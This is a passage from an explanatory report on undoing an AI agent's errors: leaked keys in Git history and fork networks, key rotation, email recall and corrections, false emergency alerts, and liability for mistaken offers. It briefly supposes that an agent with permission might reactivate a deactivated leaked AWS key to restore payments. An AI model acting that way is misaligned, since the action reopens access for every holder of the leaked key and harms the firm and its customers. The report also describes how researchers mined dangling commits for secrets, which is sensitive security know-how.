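An ordinary push can only add to a branch. If the restored agent builds a new commit on A and pushes it, GitHub rejects the push because the branch on GitHub has two commits that the agent's copy lacks. The agent can download and merge them, which brings the key back onto its machine, or it can force the push. In *How to Scan Force Pushed Commits for Secrets*, Leon, who works at a company that makes software for finding leaked credentials (Truffle Security), explains that a force-push makes the server move the branch pointer to the sender's commit, even if that discards part of the history.

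The table shows what each attempt at a clean-up does to the three commits.

| What the firm does | Branch points to | Reachable | Unreachable | Where the key still is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | C | A, B, C | None | B and C |
| Deletes the settings file in a new commit, D | D | A, B, C, D | None | B and C |
| Moves the branch back to A and force-pushes | A | A | B, C | B and C |
| Rewrites B and C without the key and force-pushes | C′ | A, B′, C′ | B, C | B and C |

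A force-push is a kind of rollback, but it doesn't remove the old commits. They become dangling commits, meaning that no branch or tag leads to them, but someone who has their identifiers can still retrieve them.

Pushed commits can survive on GitHub because, as it wrote in 2022, it doesn't normally remove unreachable data, except occasionally to get rid of something sensitive such as a password. On an ordinary computer, the commits would eventually disappear. According to Git's manual, its clean-up command by default deletes unreachable objects once they are two weeks old.

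### Where the commit survives

GitHub's own storage is only one of the places where B may still exist.

| Place | What it holds | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The host's storage | The whole commit | The host |
| Cached views | A web page showing the commit | The host |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | Read-only references that keep the commit reachable | The host |
| Forks (linked copies of the repository) | The commit, through shared storage | The forks' owners and the host, together |
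| Clones on other people's machines | The whole commit | Each clone's owner |
| Public archives of source code | The whole commit, if the archive copied it in time | The archive |
| Public archives of GitHub events | The commit's identifier, but no files | The archive |

Other hosts keep commits too. Atlassian's *What to do if you've committed sensitive data* says that unwanted commits probably still exist on Bitbucket after a force-push, and that users need to ask support to delete them.

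Two large archives deliberately preserve commits that a project has removed. Software Heritage visits public repositories from time to time and saves their complete state, so a copy saved before a rewrite still contains the commits that the rewrite removed. World of Code also collects public repositories and never deletes a commit it has collected, according to *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (Mockus, 2026). Mockus checked 1.12 billion commits from GitHub's public event feed and found 53% of them in World of Code.

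Archives are more likely to miss a commit that stays up only briefly. Rapaport and colleagues compared successive archive visits to 111 million repositories and found altered histories in 1.1% of them. Mockus used the event feed, which records each push, and found force-pushes in about 25% of 78 million repositories. The studies cover different sets of repositories, but one likely reason for the gap is that many commits are added and removed between visits.

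### Deleting a repository that others have forked

A developer who wants to change someone else's project on GitHub usually starts by forking it. The fork has its own branches and settings, but the original and all its forks form a network that shares one store of Git objects. According to a GitHub reply in the forum thread *Why did a branch in a fork show up in the original repo?*, they share it so that a commit in both the original and a fork takes up space only once.

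Suppose an outside developer forks the booking website after commit A and never updates the fork. The agent then pushes B and C, and the firm deletes its repository. The developer never downloaded B, but it is in the shared store, so people can still open it through the fork. As McCarthy and Cohen (2025) write in *The Forensic Trail On GitHub*, "deleting a fork is just deleting a pointer".

According to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, if an owner deletes a public repository, the oldest active public fork replaces it at the head of the network. If the owner makes it private instead, the public forks stay public in a separate network. Only deleting a private repository also deletes its private forks, and even then people keep the clones on their own machines.

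### What researchers found in deleted commits

Leon tested three situations in 2024 and could still read the commits in each (*Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*).

- Someone forks a public repository, commits to the fork and deletes the fork. The commits remain available through the original.
- Someone deletes a public repository that has a fork. Its commits remain available through the fork, including those the fork never downloaded.
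- A company keeps a private fork for internal features and later makes the original public. Commits that it pushed to the fork before that moment become public too.

To see whether this exposed real secrets, Leon checked three popular repositories belonging to a large AI company and found 40 working keys in deleted forks. Users had probably pasted these keys into example files, tried out the code and then deleted their forks. This sample of three hand-picked repositories doesn't measure how common such leaks are, but it shows that deleting a fork doesn't protect a key. In another case, a major technology company had published the private key of an employee's GitHub account, which had wide access to the company's code. The company deleted the repository immediately, but someone had already forked it, so Leon could still open the commit.

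A year later, the security researcher Sharon Brizinov studied force-pushes on a much larger scale in *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*. Brizinov used a public archive of GitHub events to list force-pushes since 2020 that had moved a branch back without adding anything, as people often do to undo a mistake. Brizinov then used software to search the abandoned commits for credentials and test which ones still worked.

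Brizinov reports finding thousands of active secrets, although Leon's later summary of the same work mentions only hundreds. Passwords for MongoDB databases were the most common kind, many of them from students' side projects. GitHub access tokens and keys for Amazon's cloud service were the most valuable, and reporting such secrets to the affected companies earned about $25,000 in bounties. One token gave administrator access to every repository of Istio, a networking program that Google, IBM and other companies use. An attacker could have used the token to put malicious code into new releases. The Istio team revoked the token soon after Brizinov reported it.

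Leon then estimated how many dangling commits such force-pushes leave behind. In a sample of 1,500 repositories, the average was about 3.7 per push. There are 15 million such pushes on record, which implies that tens of millions of these commits are still available. Some were gone, either because GitHub had cleaned up its storage or because someone had asked it to delete them. Brizinov found one still available after ten years.

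Both studies probably understate the problem. Brizinov's method skipped force-pushes that replace old commits with new ones, as when a careful developer rewrites B and C without the key. Mockus counted 166.7 million force-pushes of all kinds, about eleven times Leon's 15 million. Most of these are probably routine tidying, so the number of secrets is unlikely to be eleven times as high. Truffle Security has a commercial interest in such findings, but GitHub doesn't dispute the mechanism.

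### What GitHub has changed since

GitHub has known about this for years, and the security company GitGuardian dates the first reports to 2018. After Leon's study, GitHub told reporters that this was "expected and documented behavior inherent to how fork networks work", according to IT Brew's *Watch out data from deleted GitHub repositories might remain online forever* (2024). GitHub's current documentation page, *Forks*, still lists among its security considerations that commits can remain accessible after a fork is deleted.

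Two changes have made GitHub's event feed less informative. *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API* (GitHub, 2024) announced that the feed would go back 30 days instead of 90. Outside archives keep copies for much longer, so this did little to hide old pushes. GitHub (2025) then removed commit summaries and counts from push events as of October 7, 2025. GitHub made both changes to cope with growth and speed up the service, not to protect secrets. Mockus found that the records from 2026 still identify the commit a branch pointed to before each push, so the identifiers of dangling commits still become public.

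GitHub has done more to stop secrets from being pushed in the first place. Since February 2024, it has by default blocked pushes to public repositories if they contain a credential it recognises, unless the developer overrides the block. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) found that this roughly halved the rate at which recognised credentials reach public code. But 51.8% of the working credentials in the study were of types the default settings don't block. The study covered only files on the main branches, so it doesn't measure dangling commits.

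### Why GitHub keeps unreachable commits

GitHub shares objects between forks mainly to save storage. In 2022 it held 18.6 petabytes of Git data, even after removing duplicates within each fork network. The need to save storage has grown since then, largely because of agents. GitHub (2026) reports that agent-driven development has accelerated sharply since December 2025 and that the company now has to plan for 30 times its current scale.

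Deleting objects can also damage a repository. Suppose GitHub decides to delete B just as a developer creates a branch that points to it. A colleague then pushes new work that builds on B, and the push leaves B out because the server still has it. If GitHub then deletes B, the colleague's work refers to a missing object, and the repository is corrupt.

This risk is now a weaker reason not to delete old commits. In 2022, GitHub described a system that moves expired objects into a separate "limbo" repository, checks the main one for damage and copies back anything missing. The company used it to shrink its own main codebase from 57 to 27 gigabytes and now calls the clean-up a hands-off process. GitHub could therefore delete far more than it does, though people the original owner has never met may still be using a commit in a fork network.

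Some users benefit from the old commits. In the forum thread *Recover commits deleted by force push*, a developer who accidentally overwrote two commits with a force-push recovered them with help from GitHub Support. McCarthy and Cohen use deleted commits to investigate attacks, since attackers often delete the evidence. Fork owners also depend on shared history, and GitHub designed its deletion rules so that they can keep working after the original repository is deleted.

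The critics mostly accept that GitHub needs shared storage. Leon objects that users reasonably expect a private repository to be private and a deleted one to be gone, and that most will never learn how a fork network works. In *The Fork Awakens*, a post on the security company Aikido's blog, Eriksen warns that an attacker can fork a trusted project and add a malicious commit, which then also appears under the trusted project's address. GitHub's website shows a warning on such commits, but the interface that other programs use to download code doesn't. Eriksen asks for an option that makes a download fail if the commit exists only in a fork.

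This request is modest, and it is hard to see a good argument against it. GitHub already detects dangling commits to show the warning, and it could use the same check to hide them from strangers while keeping them in storage. Its reasons for storing them don't require it to show them to everyone. Hiding them would break old links and make some accidental losses harder to repair, so project owners might reasonably want to choose for themselves.

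### GitHub's procedure for removing a commit

GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* describes how to remove a file from a project's whole history. For the booking website, the procedure would go roughly as follows.

1. Revoke or replace the payment key.
2. Merge or close all open pull requests, since the rewrite can make their comments disappear.
3. Make a fresh clone and use a tool called git-filter-repo to rewrite the history without the settings file. Check the result, including any other names the file has had.
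4. Force-push all branches and tags. If the repository has protections against force-pushes, switch them off while doing this.
5. Ask the host to finish the job, and give it the repository's name, the number of affected pull requests and the first commit that changed. On github.com this is a request to GitHub Support. On a company's own GitHub server, the site administrator does it. The host removes the pull requests' references to the commit, deletes the unreachable objects and clears the cached views.
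6. Have everyone with a clone delete it and download a new one, or clean it up carefully.

The fifth step works only if no branch, tag, pull request or fork in the network still refers to the commit. If an outside developer's fork has a branch containing B, the firm has to ask that developer to remove it or delete the fork.

A developer who refuses to remove the key from a fork can delay the clean-up for some time. GitHub has a separate policy for removing private information from other people's repositories, which it calls an "exceptional service" for high-risk content such as working credentials. The firm must name every affected fork or, if the network has more than 100 repositories, state that most of them probably contain the key. GitHub usually gives the fork's owner a chance to remove the material or dispute the request first, and it sets no deadline for its review.

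The rewrite causes problems even when it succeeds. Every commit from B onwards gets a new identifier, so any program that relies on the old ones may fail. Digital signatures on commits become invalid, and GitHub can no longer show what changed in some closed pull requests. Work that colleagues push to the old branches during the clean-up may be lost.

The key can also return to GitHub with the old commits if a colleague with an old clone downloads the new history, merges it and pushes. An agent restored from a snapshot saved between commit B and the clean-up can do the same, because the snapshot contains the old history. The firm should delete or replace such snapshots when it cleans up the clones. Its gateway log should also include the identifiers of pushed commits, since GitHub's support team needs the one for B.

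*Silent Success* (2026) describes a more drastic fix. Its author had committed a list of confidential terms that was meant to keep those terms out of the project. A later commit removed the list, but it was still in the history. The host might have kept the old objects for an unknown time after a force-push, so the author deleted the whole repository and created a new one from a single clean commit. This loses the project's history, and it only makes sense if nobody has forked the repository.

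Neither route removes the key from a stranger's clone or a public archive, and GitHub can't tell the firm who has read it. The rewrite can draw attention to the key, because anyone with an old clone can compare the two histories and see what the firm removed. An older version of GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* therefore told users to consider any data they had pushed "to be compromised". The current version lists replacing the key as the first step and says this may be enough without rewriting the history. If the agent had pushed something the firm can't replace, such as unreleased code or a customer list, the full procedure would be worth the trouble, but it would still be only a partial fix.

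## What does replacing an exposed credential repair?

The firm with the booking website can't delete its payment key from every clone and archive, but it can make those copies useless by rotating the key, which means issuing a new one and revoking the old one. Few repairs for an agent's mistakes are as complete. Once the payment service refuses the old key, the firm doesn't have to find the copies, which helps because leaked keys spread. *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Truffle Security searched code, datasets and other public sources for leaked keys to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and found 43% of them more than once.

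Replacing an exposed key only blocks uses of the old key after the firm revokes it. Suppose the agent pushed the key at 14:00 and the firm revoked it at 16:00. If a stranger used the key at 15:00 to download the customer list, the stranger still has the list. The stranger may also have registered a webhook that makes the payment service send the details of every new booking to an outside address. The webhook keeps running after 16:00 because it doesn't need the key.

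*How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover* (Rudgers, 2026) describes attackers who found AWS keys in a public storage folder and had full administrative control of the account in under ten minutes. An administrator can create new users with their own keys, which still work after the owner revokes the exposed key.

### The steps of a full rotation

In a routine rotation, the firm would go through these steps in order.

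1. Issue a new key.
2. Move every program that uses the old key to the new one. For the booking website, this might include the accounting software and the agent itself. Access logs show where a key is in use, and AWS recommends checking them before a rotation.
3. Revoke the old key, then try it to confirm that the service refuses it.
4. End open sessions and cancel any tokens that someone obtained with the old key. Some services exchange a long-lived key for a temporary token, which can keep working until it expires.
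5. Read the access logs for the whole exposure period, from the push until the last moment the old key worked.
6. Search for access left behind, such as new users, keys, webhooks or changed permissions.

The fifth step may be impossible if the leak is old and the service keeps its logs for only a few weeks. The firm then has to assume that someone used the key.

The owner of an exposed GitHub token has to check every repository and package it could change, which can be a lot of work. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about 10 million websites for exposed keys and found 119 working GitHub tokens. Together they gave access to 9,720 repositories, and one token alone reached 3,496. Twenty of the tokens could publish packages.

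### Should the firm revoke the key first?

The order above keeps the website running, but the leaked key also keeps working until the third step. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* recommends invalidating an exposed key before creating and installing a new one. Truffle Security has a commercial reason to stress urgency, but its own test and others support acting quickly.

The company put canary keys, which alert their owner when someone tries them, in one public repository on each of three hosts. In the first hour, the GitHub key was used 43 times and the GitLab key twice, while the Bitbucket key was not used in 48 hours. One repository per host is a tiny sample, and some scanners recognise and avoid canary keys. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public* (2026) describes a larger test on GitHub, with a live AWS key in each of 75 private repositories. Codatus made each repository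 public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours, and the repositories went unnoticed for about six minutes.

Many of those who try an exposed key are not thieves. In an older test by the SANS Internet Storm Center, attempts to use a key posted to GitHub also began within minutes, but almost all came from a single company. The firm whose key was exposed can't assume the attempts are harmless, because it won't know who has the key until it has read the logs.

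Revoking a credential before replacing it usually causes an outage, and even the routine order, replacing it first, can cause one. On March 21, 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare was rotating credentials for its storage service, with no leak involved. Jones explains in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* that engineers left out one setting, which sent the new credentials to a development copy of the service. They then deleted the old credentials, which the live service was still using. For 67 minutes, every attempt to store data failed, as did about 35% of attempts to read it. Cloudflare now requires engineers to see the new credential's identifier in the storage system's logs before they delete the old one.

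The deletion took time to spread through the storage system, so the failures began an hour later. A leaked key can likewise keep working after it is revoked, so the exposure period ends when the service starts rejecting the key.

Replacing credentials slowly is dangerous if an intruder already has access. In late February 2026, attackers extracted a privileged token from the automation behind Trivy, a free security scanner. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, disclosed the breach on March 1 and replaced credentials, but its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the company missed some that still worked. A separate Aqua Security advisory adds that the replacement took a few days, during which the attackers could have used an old token to steal the new credentials. The attackers published a malicious version of Trivy on March 19. Aqua removed it within hours,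 but they published more on March 22.

If an intruder can read the place where a firm stores its new keys, the intruder will get each replacement too, so the firm has to cut off that access before it issues any. Otherwise, the firm can revoke the old key first or replace it first, depending on whether a thief or an outage would do more harm. The booking website would lose some bookings if it couldn't take payments for half an hour, but a stranger with the key could take customers' data, so the firm should revoke first. A hospital that needs a key to open patient records might reasonably accept a few more minutes of exposure to keep those records available.

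AWS customers can deactivate an access key before deleting it, and AWS suggests reactivating the key if a forgotten program stops working. This is convenient in a routine rotation, but reactivating a leaked key also restores access for anyone else who has it.

### The CISA leak

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to make this choice in May 2026. A contractor caused the leak, but the repair would have been the same if an AI agent had caused it. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site, reports that the contractor created a public GitHub repository called "Private-CISA" on November 13, 2025, and that passwords and keys for many internal systems accumulated there. The contractor had switched off GitHub's default block on publishing secrets. One file contained administrative credentials for three accounts on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work.

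Nine automated alerts from GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, went unanswered. CISA began its response on May 15, when a reporter got in touch. The repository went offline soon afterwards, but the AWS keys worked for another 48 hours. In its review, CISA attributes the delay to the complexity of its systems and their connections with federal and industry partners. It also had no written procedure for a leak on GitHub and had to write one during the response.

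CISA did well to save a copy of the repository, take its development environment offline, and replace every credential in the environments the contractor administered, including those that hadn't leaked. The saved copy showed which credentials had leaked. Truffle Security warns that developers who simply delete a repository may no longer know which key to revoke.

CISA concluded from its logs that the leaked credentials "were not used outside of CISA's environments" and that no mission or customer data was exposed. But Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant, told Krebs on Security that he had confirmed the keys could log in to all three accounts, so at least one outsider did use them. CISA may have meant only that nobody used them to reach systems beyond its own.

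The slow rotation added two days to a six-month exposure. Answering the first alert would probably have helped much more than rotating faster. Krebs on Security's *Lessons Learned from CISA’s Recent GitHub Leak* (2026) quotes GitGuardian researcher Guillaume Valadon making the same point.

### How many leaked keys still work?

Most owners of leaked keys take months or years to revoke them, if they ever do. Three of the four measurements below come from companies that sell secret scanning. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) follows secrets from 2022, and Truffle Security did the other two. The fourth is by Demir and colleagues, who are university researchers. They notified owners before checking again, as did Truffle Security in its GitLab and Bitbucket study.

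| Study | Keys in the sample | When they were tested again | Share still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian | Secrets from public code that worked in 2022 | January 2025 and January 2026 | Nearly 70%, then 64% |
| Truffle Security | More than 22,000 working secrets found on GitLab and Bitbucket in autumn 2025 | Six months later | 80.9% |
| Truffle Security, reported by Muncaster | 10,616 complete AWS key pairs from public sources | 2026 | 88% |
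| Demir and colleagues | 1,175 working keys from public websites | 14 days and 172 days after the first notices | 74%, then 56% |

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a study of how agents handle credentials, warns against treating vendors' figures like peer-reviewed research. In this case, the academic figures show the same pattern but are somewhat lower, perhaps because a key on a live website is more likely to have an attentive owner.

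The 88% for AWS keys is the hardest to interpret. Truffle Security writes that it "re-verified" these keys, which suggests they had already passed an earlier test. If so, the sample leaves out keys that their owners revoked quickly. A working key may also give access only to an abandoned test project. But 768 of the AWS keys belonged to companies and had full administrative rights, so many of these leaks are serious.

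GitGuardian also found that owners had already revoked 23% of the secrets that leaked in 2025, but only 36% of those that leaked in 2022. An owner who doesn't revoke a secret in the first year will probably not do so for a long time.

Many owners try to fix a leak without revoking the key. Demir and colleagues found that owners removed half of the exposed keys from their websites within two weeks of the first notice but revoked only 26%. They call removal without revocation "partial remediation" because copies of the page survive elsewhere. Truffle Security found that in 33% of repositories with working secrets, someone had overwritten the file but left the key in the history. In 0.9%, someone had rewritten the history but hadn't revoked the key.

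GitGuardian says teams don't replace exposed keys because they fear outages. Demir and colleagues suggest that some owners think removing the exposed key from view is enough, while others use one key for several purposes and find it hard to replace. Automatic reporting seems to help. GitHub reports recognised keys to the services that issued them, and Truffle Security found that AWS keys exposed on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those on GitLab and Bitbucket.

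Some evidence suggests that AI coding tools increase the number of leaked keys. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* reports that GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of public commits co-authored by Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. This correlation doesn't show that an agent is more likely to leak secrets than the same developer would be on the same task. People may use Claude Code more for new projects or larger commits, which could contain more secrets whoever writes them.

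### When a restore brings back the old key

A rollback can undo part of a finished rotation. If the firm rotates its payment key on Monday, and on Wednesday an employee restores the web server's settings from a checkpoint saved on Sunday, the settings will contain the old key again. The effect depends on whether that key still works.

- **The firm deleted it.** The website can't take payments, for the same reason that Cloudflare's storage failed. If the rollback also erased the only record of the new key, the firm has to issue a third, and the second becomes an orphaned effect.
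- **The firm only deactivated it.** The website fails in the same way, but there is a tempting and dangerous fix. AWS lets an administrator reactivate such a key with one command. An employee might do this to get payments working, as might an agent with the necessary permission, and every leaked copy would then work too.
- **The firm hadn't revoked it yet.** The website works, so nobody notices that it has gone back to the old key. When the firm completes the rotation, the website fails. Cloudflare's rule of checking the logs just before deletion would catch this.

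If the firm runs the service that checks its keys, restoring that service's database can undo the revocation, much as restoring Vault's database made a used token valid again.

Evidence on how often old keys return is indirect. Demir and colleagues counted 706 exposures on websites two weeks after their first notices and 1,019 after 172 days, a rise they attribute to accidental re-exposure. Truffle Security found that in 5.9% of repositories, a secret reappeared after a developer had removed one. Neither study separates restores from other causes, such as a developer copying old code.

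The best protection is to keep keys out of checkpoints. The settings can contain a reference to a secrets vault instead, so a restored website fetches the current key from the vault. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) evaluates a similar arrangement for agents, with a vault between the model and the services it calls. The firm would still need to record each rotation outside the vault, using the keys' identifiers but not the keys themselves. Otherwise, after restoring the vault from a backup, it couldn't tell which keys were out of date.

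## Can a message sent in error be corrected?

A sender can sometimes stop a message in the first few seconds, or delete it from some mailboxes later. Otherwise the sender can only correct it with a second message, and the recipient ends up with both. Revoking an exposed key makes every copy of it useless, but a message can't be revoked this way because it has its effect when someone reads it.

### What happens after "send"

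In the billing example, the agent emailed a customer the wrong price. The firm's mail server passed the email to the customer's server, which accepted it and took over delivery. Internet mail has no standard command for taking a message back after that point.

Deleting the email from the firm's Sent folder does not affect the other copies. The customer's server put one in the mailbox, and the customer's phone and laptop each downloaded one too. The phone may have shown the first lines in a notification, so the customer could read the price without opening the email. A forwarding rule may have sent another copy to an accountant, and many companies archive all incoming mail.

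Messages on workplace chat services such as Slack are easier to retract. The same company runs the service for sender and recipients, so a sender can often delete a message for everyone, though some people may already have read it.

### Undo send and recall

Gmail's "undo send" delays each email and lets the sender cancel it during the delay, as Ask Leo!'s *How Does “Undo Send” Work?* explains. It can't retrieve an email that has already gone out. According to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, users can set the delay to 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. That is enough to catch a wrong address, but not a wrong price that an employee notices 20 minutes later. The Undo button is part of Gmail's own screens, so an agent that sends mail through an API may not get the delay. A firm can add its own longer delay, like the gate that Atomix puts in front of an agent's emails.

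Recall is a request to delete a message after delivery. The best-known version is in Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* explains that recall now removes even messages that have been read, unless an administrator turns this off. Outlook's dialog box still mentions only unread messages. Until August 2026, recall worked only within one organisation. Microsoft then began extending it to messages sent to other organisations, under the conditions in *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026).

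| Where the copy is | Can the sender delete it? |
|---|---|
| A colleague's mailbox in the same organisation | Usually, even if the colleague has read it |
| A mailbox at another organisation that uses Microsoft 365 | Only if that organisation has switched on outside recalls and listed the sender's organisation as trusted |
| Gmail, Proton Mail or another company's service | No |
| A copy that a recipient forwarded by hand or with an inbox rule | No |
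| A copy under a legal hold, for instance for a lawsuit | No, although it disappears from the ordinary mailbox |

Recalls from other organizations are off by default, so a sender probably can't recall a message from most customers' mailboxes. Senders who mistakenly send a confidential email to a Gmail address "can do nothing about it", according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026). The feature is more useful between companies that work closely together and have agreed to trust each other's recalls.

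A Microsoft employee has written that 98% of the millions of message recalls people attempt each day succeed. Hardly any of the failures involved outside recipients, probably because people seldom try to recall those messages, so the figure doesn't show how often emails to customers can be recalled. A successful recall also means only that Exchange deleted the message. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023) points out that the recipient may have read or printed it first. A message that disappears after someone has read it can be confusing, so administrators can have Exchange notify recipients of a recall, according to Neowin's *Microsoft announces new updates for message recall feature in Exchange Online*.

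An agent checking its own recall could easily misread the result. Exchange keeps trying to recall the message for up to 24 hours. Afterwards, its message log shows the recall request as "Failed" whether or not the recall worked, and the true result appears in a separate detail field. An agent that read only the status during reconciliation would record every successful recall as not done.

### Correcting a message to 50,000 people

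Suppose a shop asks its agent to email 60,000 customers a code for 5% off, and the agent writes 50%. By the time an employee notices, the agent has sent 50,000 of the emails. The mail service has recorded that 12,000 recipients opened theirs, and 400 of those have ordered with the code. The employee could proceed as follows.

1. Stop the queue, which saves the last 10,000 customers from getting the email. Pause the agent too, along with any scheduled follow-up such as a "last chance" reminder.
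2. Disable the code and correct the page that the email links to. This makes the offer unusable in every copy of the email, including those that people open next week.
3. Find out exactly who received what. The mail service's delivery log is the place to look, since a restored agent may have no record of the mailing and may even send it again.
4. Decide whether a correction would help.
5. If so, send it through the same channel and from the same address as the original.
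6. Say what was wrong, what is right and what the reader needs to do, and put the main point in the subject line: "Our offer today is 5% off, not 50%".

| Customers | Number | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the queue | 10,000 | Sends no correction, and later sends the right offer |
| Received the email, no recorded opening | 38,000 | Sends the correction |
| Opened it, no order | 11,600 | Sends the correction |
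| Ordered with the code | 400 | Writes to them separately about their orders |

The 38,000 are the hardest group to decide about. If the only mistake were a misspelt product name, the shop should not send a correction, because it would draw their attention to something most of them would never have seen. The shop should correct a wrong price, because the email is still in their mailboxes and a customer who tries the code on Saturday will feel cheated when it fails.

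The shop also can't be sure they haven't read it. Mail services usually count an email as opened when the recipient's mail program loads an invisible image. Some programs load images before anyone reads the email, so the count of 12,000 includes people who never saw the offer. It also misses people who saw the offer in programs that block images.

A correction reaches fewer people than the size of the mailing suggests. The first email had an open rate of 24%. If the correction has the same rate, and people open the two emails independently, 9,120 of the 12,000 people who opened the original won't open the correction. The actual number should be lower, because people who open one email from a shop are more likely to open the next. Still, the risk is a good reason to put the correction in the subject line, which people can read without opening the email.

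The shop could charge the 400 buyers the full price minus 5%, but honouring the code may be cheaper. If the average order is worth $60 before any discount, the mistake costs $27 per order, or $10,800 in total, and arguing with 400 customers could easily cost more.

### Do people believe corrections?

People may keep using wrong information after reading a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment published in 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers who remembered the correction still brought up the paint and gas when they explained the fire. They did so less when the correction also gave another cause.

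Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies of this effect in a 2020 meta-analysis. On average, a small part of the error's influence survived the correction. Corrections worked less well after a delay or when people had seen the error several times, and better when they came from the source of the error. This supports correcting quickly, from the original address, and giving the right price instead of just calling the old one a mistake. Repeating the wrong price in the correction seems fairly safe, because later studies have mostly not found that repetition strengthens the error, as psychologists once worried it would.

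Most of the experiments used news reports or invented events, not emails from shops. Few customers have a strong reason to keep believing that a discount is 50%, so they are probably easier to correct than people with a political belief. It is harder for a shop to get customers to read the correction than to get them to believe it.

### Two false emergency alerts

US officials have studied in detail how two false emergency alerts were corrected. Neither involved an AI agent, but both show what happens after a mass message is sent. Mobile carriers deliver Wireless Emergency Alerts to every compatible phone in a chosen area.

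| | Hawaii, January 13, 2018 | Los Angeles County, January 9, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False message | A ballistic missile is on its way | An evacuation warning for "your area" |
| Who received it | People across the state | Nearly 10 million people, instead of those near one fire |
| Time to cancellation | 5 minutes | 2 minutes 47 seconds |
| Time to correction through the same system | 38 minutes | About 20 minutes |

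According to the timeline in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), presented to the Federal Communications Commission, a warning officer in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent an alert. The state's emergency agency knew almost at once that the alert was false, and its director told the governor within two minutes. Cancelling the alert stopped equipment from transmitting it again, but it didn't remove the alert from phones or tell anyone that they were safe. So many worried residents called the agency that some couldn't get through.

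The agency posted a correction on Facebook and Twitter after 13 minutes, a time that the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* confirms. The governor shared it four minutes later, delayed because he didn't know his Twitter password. Staff didn't meet to discuss a second phone alert until 20 minutes after the first. They then called the federal agency that runs the alert system to check which category to use, and settled the question within 45 seconds of getting through.

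Most of this delay was avoidable. The agency had never planned for a false alert and had no correction ready to send. It has since written a template for corrections. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that the FCC would recommend sending corrections over the same systems as the false alert and by other means. A correction on Twitter missed everyone who had seen the alert on a phone and didn't use Twitter.

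Los Angeles County was faster, but its alert was harder to correct because a real fire was burning. According to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025), the county's software failed to upload the map of the evacuation area and didn't warn staff that it was missing, so the alert went to the whole county. The county then had to tell most people to ignore the warning without misleading the few who needed to take it seriously.

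The original wording made this worse because someone 50 kilometres from the fire couldn't tell from "your area" that the warning was for somebody else. The congressional report suggested naming the places instead, such as Calabasas and Agoura Hills, according to the Long Beach Post (2025). An agent can also include identifying details in its messages, such as the order number in a delivery notice, so that a person who gets one by mistake can see that it isn't theirs.

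Over the following days, some phones in Los Angeles kept showing alerts although none were active. Emergency staff were as confused as residents. Kofsky (2025), in *As Eaton blaze burned in January, officials were just as confused*, quotes one coordinator's text to a colleague: "We didn't send anything out. Promise". Los Angeles County (2025) at first relayed federal partners' explanation that telecom equipment was sending stored messages as its power came back. The congressional report attributed the alerts to network overload, long alert durations and a lack of unique message identifiers, and rejected downed cell towers as the cause.

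Phones are supposed to suppress an alert they have already shown, but the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2026) explains that each carrier labels alerts with its own identifiers. A phone that roams onto another carrier's network therefore treats an old alert as new. One carrier uses different identifiers for each generation of its network, so its customers can get a repeat without roaming. The FCC considers these differing identifiers a potential source of some of the Los Angeles repeats and has proposed one identifier per alert for all networks. A bank likewise fails to recognise a repeated payment if it arrives under a new idempotency key.

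The county has also added the date and time to its message templates. This lets readers recognise an old alert, though it doesn't prevent repeats. It is an easy precaution for any automated message that could arrive late or twice.

### When does a mistaken offer bind the sender?

The shop may not be free to withdraw its 50% discount from the 400 people who used it. In common-law countries such as the US and the UK, a sender can usually withdraw an offer only until someone accepts it. Many advertisements only invite customers to place orders, which the shop can refuse, so they don't count as offers. But if the shop's website automatically accepted the 400 orders, it may have made 400 contracts, even though no employee saw them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did.

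Courts often refuse to enforce a contract when the buyer knew that the price was a mistake. In 2003, an employee of a Singapore retailer accidentally priced a S$3,854 laser printer at S$66 during a training exercise. Six buyers ordered about 1,600 printers, and the website automatically confirmed the orders. The courts did not make the retailer honour them because the buyers had realised that the price was wrong. The shop with the 50% code has a weaker defence because half-price sales are common.

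A company can also owe compensation for wrong information that isn't an offer. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer because its website chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers. The correct rule was on another page of the website, but the tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have known which page to trust.

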